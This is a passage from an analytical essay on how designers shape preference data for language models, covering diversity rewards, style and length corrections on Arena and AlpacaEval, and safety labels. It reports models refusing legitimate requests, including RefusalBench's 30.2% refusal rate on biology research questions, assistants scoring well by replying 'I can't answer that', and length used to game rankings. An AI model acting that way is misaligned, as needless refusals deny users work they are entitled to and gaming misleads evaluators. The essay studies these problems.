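Researchers have since found ways to get more variety with less loss of quality. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply an answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its multiplier is 2/3. The remaining two jokes each differ from all the others, so their multiplier is 1. A bug joke with a quality score of 0.9 then earns 0.6, while a different joke with a quality score of 0.7 earns 0.7. The rule can therefore rank a worse joke above a better one, which DivPO can't do with ρ below 50%.

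On a test that counts distinct answers to the same prompt, a small Llama model scored 5.28 before training, 2.08 after training on quality alone, 4.34 after DivPO and 5.49 after the new method, DARLING. DARLING also did best on the quality benchmarks, which used language models as judges, so training for variety need not reduce quality.

In a less encouraging example from the paper, a user shopping for a leather wallet asks for a single website to try first, without the reasoning. The original model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with several lines of reasons. Li and colleagues present this as a success for diversity, but the user would see only one of the four answers and so would not benefit from the differences between them. The user would also get the explanation they had asked the assistant to leave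 out.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method that lets whoever runs the assistant switch variety on or off. During training, the model answers each prompt in six numbered roles. An answer earns a larger diversity reward the more it differs from the most similar of the other five, but only if it passes a quality threshold based on the original model's answers. When the researchers removed the threshold and rewarded only diversity, the answers became more varied but much less accurate. After training, including the numbered roles produces varied answers, and leaving them out gives the standard behaviour, which suits a question such as when Einstein was born. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original. It also beat DivPO on both diversity and general ability.

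Even with a quality threshold, a rule against repetition can favour answers that fit the question less well. Asked for one well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The MoDA model, answering in six roles, gave six different titles, including *The Night Fire* and *The Night Tiger*. The repeated answer was arguably better, because the user wanted a book that many lists agree on.

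Some designers reward variety for reasons that have little to do with readers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains models to vary their answers because one method of detecting invented facts relies on that variation. In its training pairs, the chosen text gives several answers in different words, and the rejected text repeats itself. The paper calls this data a "human preference dataset", though a rule set in advance determines which text counts as preferred.

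### Variety as a way to find one good item

A designer can also arrive at variety without valuing it. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that people use only a few of the items on a list, as when someone choosing a film for the evening watches just one.

In their model, a user wants exactly one type of item on a given occasion, and the recommender is given the probability of each type but not which one the user wants. An item of the wrong type is worth nothing, and the value of an item of the right type varies at random. The recommender is given the spread of these values but not the value of any particular item.

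Suppose a user wants romance with probability 0.7 and action with probability 0.3, and the values of films follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so great films are rarer than good ones. Each romance film then adds 0.7 to a list's expected value, and each action film adds 0.3. If the aim is the highest total over ten films, the best list is all romance, with a total of 7, while a list of seven romance and three action films totals 5.8.

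The result changes if the aim is the highest expected value of the best film on the list. With exponential values, the best of *a* films is worth 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a* on average, so the *a*-th film of a genre adds 1/*a*, and only when the user wants that genre. The seventh romance film adds 0.7/7 = 0.1, and the third action film adds 0.3/3 = 0.1. An eighth romance film would add less than the third action film does, so the best split is seven romance films and three action films. The best film on that list is worth 2.37 on average, compared with 2.05 on the all-romance list. The split matches the user's 70/30 habits even though the designer added no preference for variety.

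That exact match depends on how film values are spread. The table applies Peng and colleagues' formulas to the case where the same user has a long list and watches one film.

| Spread of values among films of the right genre | Romance | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Every film either pleases or doesn't, with the same chance | 50% | 50% |
| Values spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum | 60% | 40% |
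| Exponential | 70% | 30% |
| Heavy-tailed (Pareto, α = 2), where a few films are worth far more than the rest | 84% | 16% |

If there is a ceiling on how good a film can be, a few romance films will soon get close to it, and the remaining places in the list are better filled with action films. It makes more sense to keep adding romance films when a few films are extraordinary, because the next one might be among them.

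The best list can even favour the less popular type. Suppose a given romance film satisfies a romance-seeker half the time, but a given action film satisfies an action-seeker only one time in five. A long list should then be about three-quarters action, because it takes more action films to be fairly sure of including one the viewer likes. People are also fussier about ice cream than about milk, which is how Peng and colleagues explain why shops give ice cream more space even though more customers want milk.

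The model doesn't account for users who want several things at once or films that belong to two genres, and many of its results are exact only for very long lists. Peng and colleagues also warn against concluding that lists should be uniform when people use every item, because the model omits other reasons for variety, such as fairness in hiring.

Peng and colleagues' argument also applies only when the assistant suggests a list. If it suggests one film to the same user, always choosing romance gets the genre right 70% of the time, while varying the genre in a 70/30 ratio gets it right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The argument therefore supports a varied answer to "suggest ten films", but doesn't support varying the reply from one user to the next when each asks for a single film.

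Choosing an answer to suit the user's tastes is more useful than varying answers at random. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated people's tastes from about 115,000 comparisons on Arena and simulated choosing among ten models' answers to each prompt. Answers chosen by the prompt alone beat the best single model's 54% of the time, which rose to 65% when the choice also took account of the user's tastes. Having a varied pool of answers was valuable mainly because it allowed a better match.

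### Whether people want varied lists

Peng and colleagues cite several studies in which users preferred diverse recommendations. More recent tests are less clear. In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) gave 22 people a film recommender for 53 days and let them switch between personalised lists and lists that MMR had made 60% genre-diverse. They clicked on 65.4% of the recommendations in the personalised lists and 62.1% of those in the diverse lists. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that users prefer personalisation and that variety works best as an option users control.

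The click rates only weakly support the claim about preference. With 1,867 recommendations, a three-point gap could easily be chance, and participants chose when to switch. Clicks per item are also the wrong measure if people want one good film. In the romance and action example, the mixed list has fewer films of the wanted genre on average, so it would get fewer clicks even though its best film is better. The evidence that people used the controls is stronger, because they changed their settings 248 times.

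*FedFlex* (2025), an earlier study of Netflix recommendations, found that most participants had no clear preference between an ordinary list and one diversified with MMR. The paper takes this as a sign that variety did little harm to satisfaction, but it is equally a sign that variety did little to improve it. The sample was also small.

People may mind repetition more when they can see it. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) examined 69 emotional-support conversations and found that users gave lower ratings on all four questions when the assistant kept using the same tactics. Only the link with willingness to use the assistant again was statistically significant, and a conversation that was going badly for other reasons might have led to both the repetition and the low rating.

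Whether variety is better also depends on the task. In interviews for *Beyond One Output* (2026), practitioners who write and test prompts for language models wanted consistent answers to factual questions but saw benefits from variety in creative writing.

Variety for one person and variety across an audience can move in opposite directions. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment with about 900,000 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries. Personalised podcast recommendations led people to listen to more podcasts, but each person's listening became less varied, while variety across all listeners increased. A designer who calls for more diversity would have to say which kind, and couldn't decide from the increase in listening, because it came with less of one kind and more of the other.

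### News and the civic case for diversity

In news, many designers defend diversity without claiming that readers want it. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right kind of diversity depends on what the media are supposed to do for democracy, and sets out four views of that role.

On the liberal view, citizens know best what they need, so a good recommender follows their interests. Cat videos and celebrity news are acceptable if citizens freely choose them. On the participatory view, citizens have a role in public life, so everyone should see the same important topics, though in articles that suit their ability and taste. On the deliberative view, the recommender should confront readers with opposing opinions in a calm and balanced tone. On the critical view, it should give extra prominence to marginalised groups and may include emotional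 or provocative writing.

Suppose a reader clicks only on football and never on immigration, and a recommender has to rank two front pages, one all football and the other with three football stories and two articles about a new immigration law. A liberal recommender would normally rank the football page higher. A participatory one would rank the mixed page higher, and a deliberative one would also check whether the two immigration articles disagreed with each other. A critical one might reject both pages if no immigrant was quoted. Of the four resulting labels, only the liberal one depends on the reader's clicks.

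Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues think each media company should choose among the four views according to its mission, and they propose measures for checking whether a recommender fits the choice. An editor at a public broadcaster has some claim to make this choice, because the public expects editors to decide what is important. That claim is less obvious for a company that only promises users what they like.

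Even organisations with a public mission do not agree on what diversity means. In *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people at a Dutch broadcaster, a news organisation and a library, and asked them to pick a diverse set of five items from fifteen. Their ideas of diversity varied so much that the researchers consider a standard definition unlikely and recommend that each organisation explain its own. They add that it has been hard to show that diversity increases user satisfaction.

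On social media, the civic case can rest on preventing harm. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) used a field experiment to simulate replacing part of a platform's personalised feed with randomly chosen posts. In the simulation, users who tended to share toxic posts shared far fewer of them when at least 80% of the feed was random, mostly because they used the platform less. The paper openly treats this as a trade-off between engagement and the spread of toxic content. If a platform labelled the random feed "preferred", the label would record the platform's decision to put reducing toxic content ahead of engagement, rather than the preference of these users, who would be using the platform less.

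### Which rules are predictions and which are goals

Peng and colleagues' lists rest on a prediction about which mix of genres helps people find a film they watch to the end. A company could test this by varying the mix and recording how often people find such a film. The liberal news recommender also rests on a prediction, but MMR with a fixed λ does so only if the designer tunes λ against this kind of evidence. If users set λ themselves, the list follows their stated preference and the designer has little to predict.

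DivPO and its successors are harder to classify because the same training affects every kind of request. Someone who wants ten story ideas probably wants them to differ, and so does a developer who needs thousands of invented people as training data. Lanchantin and colleagues mention both uses. Favouring rare answers is a reasonable guess about what users want in these cases, though the experiments did not test it on users. It is a poor guess for someone who wants one place to buy a wallet. A designer could still defend the rule there on social grounds, for example that millions of people shouldn't all be sent to the same shop, but that is a separate goal and needs its own argument. The principle that answers with equal rewards should be equally likely, which Lanchantin and colleagues state as an ideal, also needs its own argument. A switch like MoDA's avoids much of the difficulty if the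 user can operate it.

The participatory, deliberative and critical recommenders pursue goals that are independent of user preference, as does a feed randomised to reduce toxic sharing. Low click rates would not show that these designs had failed. It would matter, though, if readers who saw opposing views did not become better informed or more tolerant, or if they closed the app.

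## Correcting votes for length, repetition and formatting

Designers can also let people vote freely and then change how much the votes count. They usually do this to reduce the advantage that long or heavily formatted answers have with voters. The individual votes stay the same, but the scores that designers compute from them change.

### Arena's style control

In August 2024, Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, ranked the small model GPT-4o-mini level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which didn't match many people's experience of the two. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, suspected that style was part of the reason. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced a correction that adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

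P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature (length in tokens, headers, bold passages or lists), and each γ is the weight of that feature. A regression estimates the weights and the models' strengths together from the votes, and the corrected ranking orders the models by strength alone.

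To get z, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' values for each feature by the sum of those values. Twenty extra tokens therefore matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60 = 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020 = 0.02). LMSYS then rescaled each feature so that one unit was one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the differences vary. Length had a weight of 0.249, and none of the other three features had a weight above 0.031.

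Suppose models X and Y format their answers alike, but X's answers are one unit longer, and X wins 53% of their battles. A 53% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.120 inside the brackets. Length accounts for 0.249, so X's strength must be 0.129 below Y's. The corrected ranking therefore puts Y above X, and the formula predicts that Y would win 53% of the time if the answers were equally long.

Controlling for length also changed the leaderboard rankings in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, fell from first to fourth, while GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

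The table gives some of the changes that LMSYS reported in 2024, for all prompts and for a subset of hard ones.

| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to the regression. A Gemini model graded each answer's tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Positive answers did somewhat better and neutral ones somewhat worse, but the weights were small (0.029 for very positive, against 0.238 for length), and emoji made almost no difference. After the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose.

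Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this was because some users asked for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me". For those users, a harsh tone was part of the task, but the regression does not account for whether users asked for it.

Corrected scores are now usually the default. Arena's leaderboard made the change in May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Arena has made at least one exception. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site switched its ranking of search assistants back to uncorrected scores in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there and needed more study.

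Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, also corrects by default. When Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) checked its live ranking in July 2026 for *What Wins a Vote?*, switching the correction on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Language models that judge answers in place of people can favour longer answers more than people do. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, define verbosity bias as a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. They compared GPT-4's choices with the human labels in Anthropic's 2022 data. GPT-4 mostly agreed when the person had chosen the longer answer, but it still tended to pick the longer answer when the person had chosen the shorter one.

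Length bias was a problem for AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test at the time. It gave a model 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 judge compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimated what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fitted a regression that predicted the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty. Then they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

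The correction made the test much harder to game. Before it, GPT-4's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when the researchers asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. Afterwards the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. Dubois and colleagues also limited how much the length term could explain, because otherwise a developer could cut short the answers its model did badly on and the regression would attribute the losses to length.

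Across 38 models, AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its rankings reflected uncorrected human votes. Better agreement with those votes is a reason to correct a machine judge that favours longer answers more than people do, but it doesn't support correcting the human votes.

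Evaluators have since turned to other tests. Huang and colleagues used Arena-Hard and WildBench, which also rely on language models as judges. WildBench's scores correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the site launched AutoEvals in July 2026 to rank models using reward models based on millions of users' votes. Reward models that learn from votes will also reproduce voters' preference for length unless their developers correct for it.

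### Telling padding from information

Neither correction measures repetition. Suppose one assistant answers the traveller from the earlier example in 100 tokens, recommending earplugs and an eye mask. A second uses 300 tokens to give the same advice three times. A third also uses 300 tokens, but adds which seat to choose and when to stop drinking coffee. If their formatting is the same, style control deducts the same amount from the second and the third. The third will still rank above the second if voters prefer it, but it loses some of its lead over the first, even though the extra length was useful.

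Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of information. They had GPT-4 write answers in several ways and then compare them with its ordinary answers. An ordinary answer pasted three times lost more often than it won, and so did answers full of broad, unrelated details. Answers that covered the subject more thoroughly won. GPT-4 was apparently rewarding information, which usually takes more words, rather than length itself.

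Saito and colleagues describe an earlier test in which researchers lengthened lists by repeating items. The weaker judges, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude, preferred the padded list more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it less than 10% of the time. Exact repetition is the easiest padding to detect, though, so a judge that catches it may still miss the same point restated in different words.

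The evidence for human voters is less direct. Zilinskas and colleagues measured how varied the vocabulary was in the answers compared in about 127,000 French votes, using the share of different words in each 50-word stretch. An answer one standard deviation more varied than its rival had 16.8% higher odds of winning, after they accounted for length, formatting and which model wrote it. This fits the idea that voters dislike repetition, although technical terms also raise the measure.

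If voters favour varied vocabulary because it is less repetitive, designers who want to discourage repetition should be careful about what they correct for. The fullest correction that Zilinskas and colleagues tested includes variety of vocabulary among the features it removes, so it may take away credit that voters gave for avoiding repetition.

Hu and colleagues proposed comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length, which avoids predicting verdicts on hypothetical answers. In one of their examples, the user only wanted to know whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred a long discussion and human judges preferred a short reply, but they agreed once the reference was about as long as the answer being tested. However, matching lengths gives a model no credit for answering briefly when a short answer is enough.

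### Whether voters want the length and formatting

Correction makes sense if long or heavily formatted answers win votes without being more useful. If people want the detail, or find a list easier to follow, the correction removes part of their preference. The French votes are the best available test, but they are inconclusive.

An answer that used one standard deviation more bold than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, or 11% once the researchers also included length and language. The full correction moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the broadest test of ability, which covered 38 of the models, scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 with the ranking corrected for formatting and 0.64 with the fully corrected one. A correction that removed superficial appeal to reveal ability should have raised the correlation. Correcting for formatting lowered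 it on all seven tests, though each drop could be due to chance. The broadest test did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, two of the models that had moved furthest on the live site.

Ability is also a questionable way to judge a ranking of preferences, since a model may solve hard problems and still explain them badly. Patterns within the votes are more informative. Bold text was associated with 39% higher odds of winning when users asked for advice and 35% higher odds when they asked for a summary, but had no detectable association when they asked for a translation. Code blocks helped in programming and hurt in ordinary writing. These patterns fit a preference for formatting where it is useful better than a general liking for decoration. However, the task categories are rough because the researchers sorted them by keywords.

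Extra length mattered far more among short answers (45% higher odds) than among long ones (6%). People may want a complete answer but lose interest in text beyond that.

However, bold text had a 16% advantage when people voted after one exchange but only 3% when they voted after several. Bold may work partly by shaping first impressions, which would matter less once voters knew more about the two models. But users choose whether to continue, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

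The case for correcting votes is stronger when developers use them as a target. Asking GPT-4 for more detail raised its AlpacaEval score by 14 points without any change to the model. On Scale AI's leaderboard, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Figures like these give developers a reason to train for longer answers, whether or not they help users.

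Huang and colleagues gave ten AI agents the votes on assistants that the agents had trained, then let them train further. The typical answer from the assistant that gained most grew from 61 tokens to 508. Even after correction for length, its rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's reference model to 35 below. The longer answers were probably better, since 61 tokens is very short for an answer to many questions, but the correction is simple and may also not fully account for so large a change in length.

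LMSYS acknowledged the main objection to its method, which is that the regression can attribute some of the benefit of correct answers to style. Working through a reasoning problem step by step makes a model's answer both longer and more likely to be right. Using a single weight for each feature also ignores differences between readers, some of whom prefer paragraphs to lists.

Some corrections require no judgment about what makes an answer good. In May 2026, Arena found that voters in one type of battle favoured the model on the left of the screen, and corrected for this because position has nothing to do with the quality of an answer. Loading time is harder to classify. Scale found that users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and controlled for that. Few people enjoy waiting, but slow models are often slow because they reason before answering. With this control alone, the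 version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length fell from second to seventh, and the control may have removed some credit for better answers.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies the formatting at random while keeping the content the same. This would show whether bold text causes people to vote for an answer, but not whether it helped them find what they needed or only impressed them. A designer would still have to decide whether either effect should count. LMSYS acknowledged that "the definition of a confounder is to some extent up to our interpretation".

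A corrected ranking can be a forecast of how people would vote if the answers had the same length and formatting, and anyone could test that by collecting such votes. Calling it a better measure of quality adds the value judgment that length and formatting should not count. The same applies to any other feature that designers treat as style. LMSYS mentioned that it might also correct for words associated with refusals, which would hide some of Arena voters' dislike of refusals.

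The judgment could also affect training data. In 5.3% of the French battles, the two models were in opposite order in the raw ranking and the ranking corrected for formatting. A developer who marked the higher-ranked model's answer as chosen would reverse the labels for those battles by switching rankings.

Zilinskas and colleagues advise sites to publish both the corrected and uncorrected rankings and to describe the correction as a choice. Arena already publishes both for text, images, search and documents, with their full history. Huang and colleagues also report both. In their uncorrected results, voters preferred NVIDIA's assistant to the best agent-trained one by 1,182 points to 1,161. Correcting for length and formatting removed nearly all of that lead, leaving 1,095 to 1,094.

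## Safety labels that rank a refusal above the answer requested

Corrections for length and formatting don't change the individual votes. Designers usually introduce safety earlier, by asking annotators or a language model to judge answers by the harm they might do. Under that instruction, a refusal can rank above the answer the user asked for. Designers often combine these labels with ordinary ones and describe the whole collection as human preference data.

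Developers have good reason to collect safety labels, because an assistant trained only on helpfulness labels tends to help with anything. Anthropic's researchers found in 2022 that such assistants were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than assistants also trained on safety labels.

### Two tasks with opposite instructions

Bai and colleagues gathered those labels in two separate collections. For the first, annotators asked a model for help with any text-based task, such as editing a document or discussing a decision, and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. For the second, they followed instructions in a pop-up headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things" to coax the model into offensive language or harmful advice, and at each turn picked the *more harmful* answer.

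The second collection therefore labelled the answer the annotator clicked as "rejected" for training and the other as "chosen". Neither label records what the annotator would want as a user, since someone pretending to plan a bank robbery, for example, has no use for either answer.

The helpfulness labels also reflected safety judgments. In their detailed instructions, the researchers wrote that the model should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests and encourage users to seek expert advice on important or sensitive questions. An annotator who followed this guidance would have had a reason to mark the earplugs answer as more *helpful* than the one with the sedative dose.

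Because annotators were asked to choose the worst answer, each choice made the conversation worse, and after the first turn the data rarely showed a good reply to a dangerous request. Assistants could easily learn to score well by simply replying "I can't answer that". Some early ones recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers would have preferred what they called a "hostage negotiator", which explains its objection and tries to talk the user out of the plan. They recommended that others collect the best answers instead, although when they had tried something similar, some annotators found it confusing to provoke harmful replies while choosing the least harmful one.

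### Setting the mixture

Over the whole project, the researchers collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, or roughly 73% to 27%. That ratio depended on how many annotators the researchers assigned to each task and for how long, not on what users wanted.

To see how much the ratio mattered, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons at a time and varied the share of each kind in steps of 10%. A reward model that saw only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, so the two sets of labels often rewarded opposite things. They also tried keeping all the data and changing its weight in training:

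total penalty = helpfulness penalty + λ × harmlessness penalty

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered the smallest reward model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4%, but the largest model's by only 1.5%. The researchers suspected that large models first classify a prompt by the collection it resembles, then apply the matching standard.

If they are right, the mixture matters most for requests that could have come from either collection, such as a question about sedatives, and little for requests that are plainly innocent or criminal. Average accuracy would hardly show this, because the test prompts came from the same two collections and most of them probably resembled one or the other.

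Designers also influence the assistant's behaviour later, when they choose the prompts it responds to during training. The researchers partly corrected the early assistants' tendency to recommend therapy by including more helpfulness prompts at this stage, without any change in the annotators' preferences.

### One score for two instructions

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. This can include an annotator's income, their mood, or the instruction they were following. The paper proves that fitting a single Bradley-Terry score to such labels ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every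 pair, and a model that can give any answer any score.

Suppose an assistant can answer the traveller's question in three ways. It can give full help by naming a sedative and a dose, give partial help by describing the kinds of sleeping aid and their risks without doses, or refuse to discuss medicines. In this invented example, 55% of the labels come from annotators told to reward helpfulness, who rank full help first, partial help second and the refusal last. The other 45% come from annotators told to put safety first, who rank partial help first, the refusal second and full help last. With 100 voters in those proportions, the points are as follows.

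| Answer | From the 55 | From the 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Partial help | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| Refusal | 0 | 45 | 45 |

In these labels, full help beats each of the other two responses 55% of the time. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to them still gives partial help the highest score, about 0.53 points above full help, because partial help always beats the refusal. The fitted model therefore predicts that partial help would beat full help in 63% of comparisons, although it did so in only 45% of them in the data.

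The winning answer depends on the mix of labels the designers choose. If a share h of the labels comes from the helpfulness task, full help gets 2h points per voter and partial help gets 2 − h, so full help wins when h is above two-thirds. Raising h from 55% to 70% would make the assistant give doses, even though no annotator's ranking had changed.

A stricter safety instruction could produce a more permissive assistant. Suppose its wording led the 45 to rank the refusal first and partial help second. The totals would then be 110 for full help, 100 for partial help and 90 for the refusal, so full help would win.

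A designer could defend partial help as a sensible compromise, since neither group ranks it last. That may be right, but it is a reason to choose a compromise deliberately, whereas the Borda count came with the formula. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the formula tends to give too little weight to extreme benefits and harms. This matters for safety because a label about a rude word can count as much as a label about a poison.

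The example simplifies real data, in which nobody ranked the same three answers under both instructions. For a more realistic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's two collections, separately and together. They then checked how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick an assistant into a harmful answer.

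| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but still ranked the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time. Nothing available to the model indicated that the safety labels should take priority when they conflicted with helpfulness.

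Their remedy is to have the model estimate a range of scores for each answer. An answer that one instruction favours and the other condemns gets a wide range. Training on the combined data widened the ranges considerably. The share of the variation in scores that the answers explained fell to 0.53, from 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone. Developers can then judge each answer by the bottom of its range. In one version of the method, this cut the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. Judging answers this way is itself a safety policy, though, because it ranks each answer by its least favourable estimate.

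### Separate labels for help and harm

Designers can keep the two apart if they know which instruction produced each label. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had annotators compare the same two answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For the traveller's question, such a dataset could record that the sedative answer was more helpful and the earplugs answer safer. Anthropic's collections could record only one of those judgments for any pair.

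Helpfulness and safety are only partly separated in the labels. The helpfulness guidelines compare two sets of directions for stealing corporate secrets and rate the shorter one as better, without penalizing either for assisting theft. Yet in one published example, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence, and the annotators labelled the answer advising against it as both safer and more helpful. They may have let safety affect both judgments, or they may have thought the advice on bribery was bad because it involved a non-disclosure agreement with the official.

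Ji and colleagues trained two models on these labels. A reward model scores helpfulness. A cost model scores harm, with positive numbers for harmful answers and negative numbers for harmless ones. The assistant then learns to raise

(reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ)

The training method raises the weight λ while the assistant's answers are over the safety limit and lowers it once they are within the limit. Suppose full help has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, partial help a reward of 1.5 and a cost of −0.5, and a refusal a reward of 0.2 and a cost of −1. If the limit is zero, partial help and the refusal both meet it. Extra safety beyond the limit brings no benefit, so partial help is the better of the two because it has the higher reward.

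Assistants trained this way improved more in both helpfulness and harmlessness than assistants trained on a single overall label. One Llama-based assistant beat its untrained version 87.4% of the time on helpfulness and 94.0% on harmlessness, compared with 84.3% and 88.6% for the assistant trained on the single label. The training methods also differed, which may explain part of the gain.

Keeping the labels separate makes the trade-off between help and harm easier to see and adjust, but the researchers' own views still determined what counted as harm. They sorted harm into 19 categories and three levels of severity. Their guidelines treat a list of swear words as unsafe, and give "organized unauthorized medium-scale protests" as an example of moderate harm, the same level as hacking a small business. Many people would reject that comparison. The annotators were, in Coyne's terms, extending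 the designers' judgment. They saw GPT-4's suggested safety labels and its reasons before deciding, and the researchers checked that finished batches matched their own standards more than 85% of the time.

### Principles in place of annotators

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic removed annotators from the harmlessness task. They wrote 16 principles and had a language model apply them in two stages. In the first, an assistant trained only for helpfulness answered a prompt designed to provoke harm. It then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, using a randomly drawn principle each time. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

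In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate model received both answers with a randomly drawn principle and judged which was better. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The judging model's probability for each answer became the label. The researchers mixed the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained one reward model on them. No person had compared the answers in about 57% of this dataset.

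A label from this process reflects the judgment of whoever wrote the principles, as the judging model interprets it. Coyne describes the method as a mixture of roles in which choosing the principles extends the designers' views, while the model supplies evidence about what the words mean from the vast amount of text it has learned from. How much each contributes depends on the principle. The words "wise" and "ethical" don't settle whether a traveller should get a sedative dose, so that label would depend mostly on the model's interpretation. It would depend much less on that interpretation if a principle prohibited giving doses.

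The researchers also chose how confident the labels could be, limiting the judging model's probabilities to between 40% and 60% when it reasoned step by step before answering. Without the limit, the model nearly always assigned one response a probability close to 100%, and assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme responses.

Written principles are also easy to revise. With too much training, the assistants became preachy and told people who asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and exaggerated replies. This seemed to help, though they judged it by reading examples and did not measure it. With human labels, they would have needed to collect new comparisons.

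Bai, Kadavath and colleagues argue that developers can't avoid choosing principles and can only leave them hidden or write them down. Anyone can read their 16 principles, which is a real advantage over tens of thousands of labels that nobody can read and summarize. But this openness doesn't show that the principles were good. The researchers said they had chosen them in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and that a wider group should develop future versions.

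Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants less harmful than the earlier ones at a similar level of helpfulness. The new assistants also almost never gave evasive replies. However, the test instructions had changed to require workers to prefer the answer that explained its objection when two answers were equally harmless. Assistants trained on human safety labels had looked far safer than those trained only for helpfulness under the old instructions, and the gap was smaller under the new instructions. The researchers had also hired different workers, so the instructions may not explain all of the change.

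Labels made by models have since become a major trend, according to Coyne (2026), because they cost much less than human labels and are easier to produce in large numbers.

### Needless refusals

Safety labels can make an assistant refuse requests that would have done no harm, so the user loses the answer and nobody is safer. *Constitutional AI* uses "harmfulness" to cover both harm to the user and help with harming others, so you can't tell from a single safety label which of the two a refusal was meant to prevent. A refusal meant to protect a traveller from a sedative denies the answer to the person it is supposed to benefit, while a refusal meant to stop a poisoner also denies it to every innocent person who asks the same question.

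Models currently refuse some legitimate requests from biology researchers. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested a panel of leading models on biological research questions at several levels of risk, and the models refused 30.2% of the time overall. Three models refused more than half of the prompts at the lowest level, which were written as legitimate research requests. A developer worried about biological weapons might accept many needless refusals to prevent one disaster, provided that refusing these questions helps prevent it.

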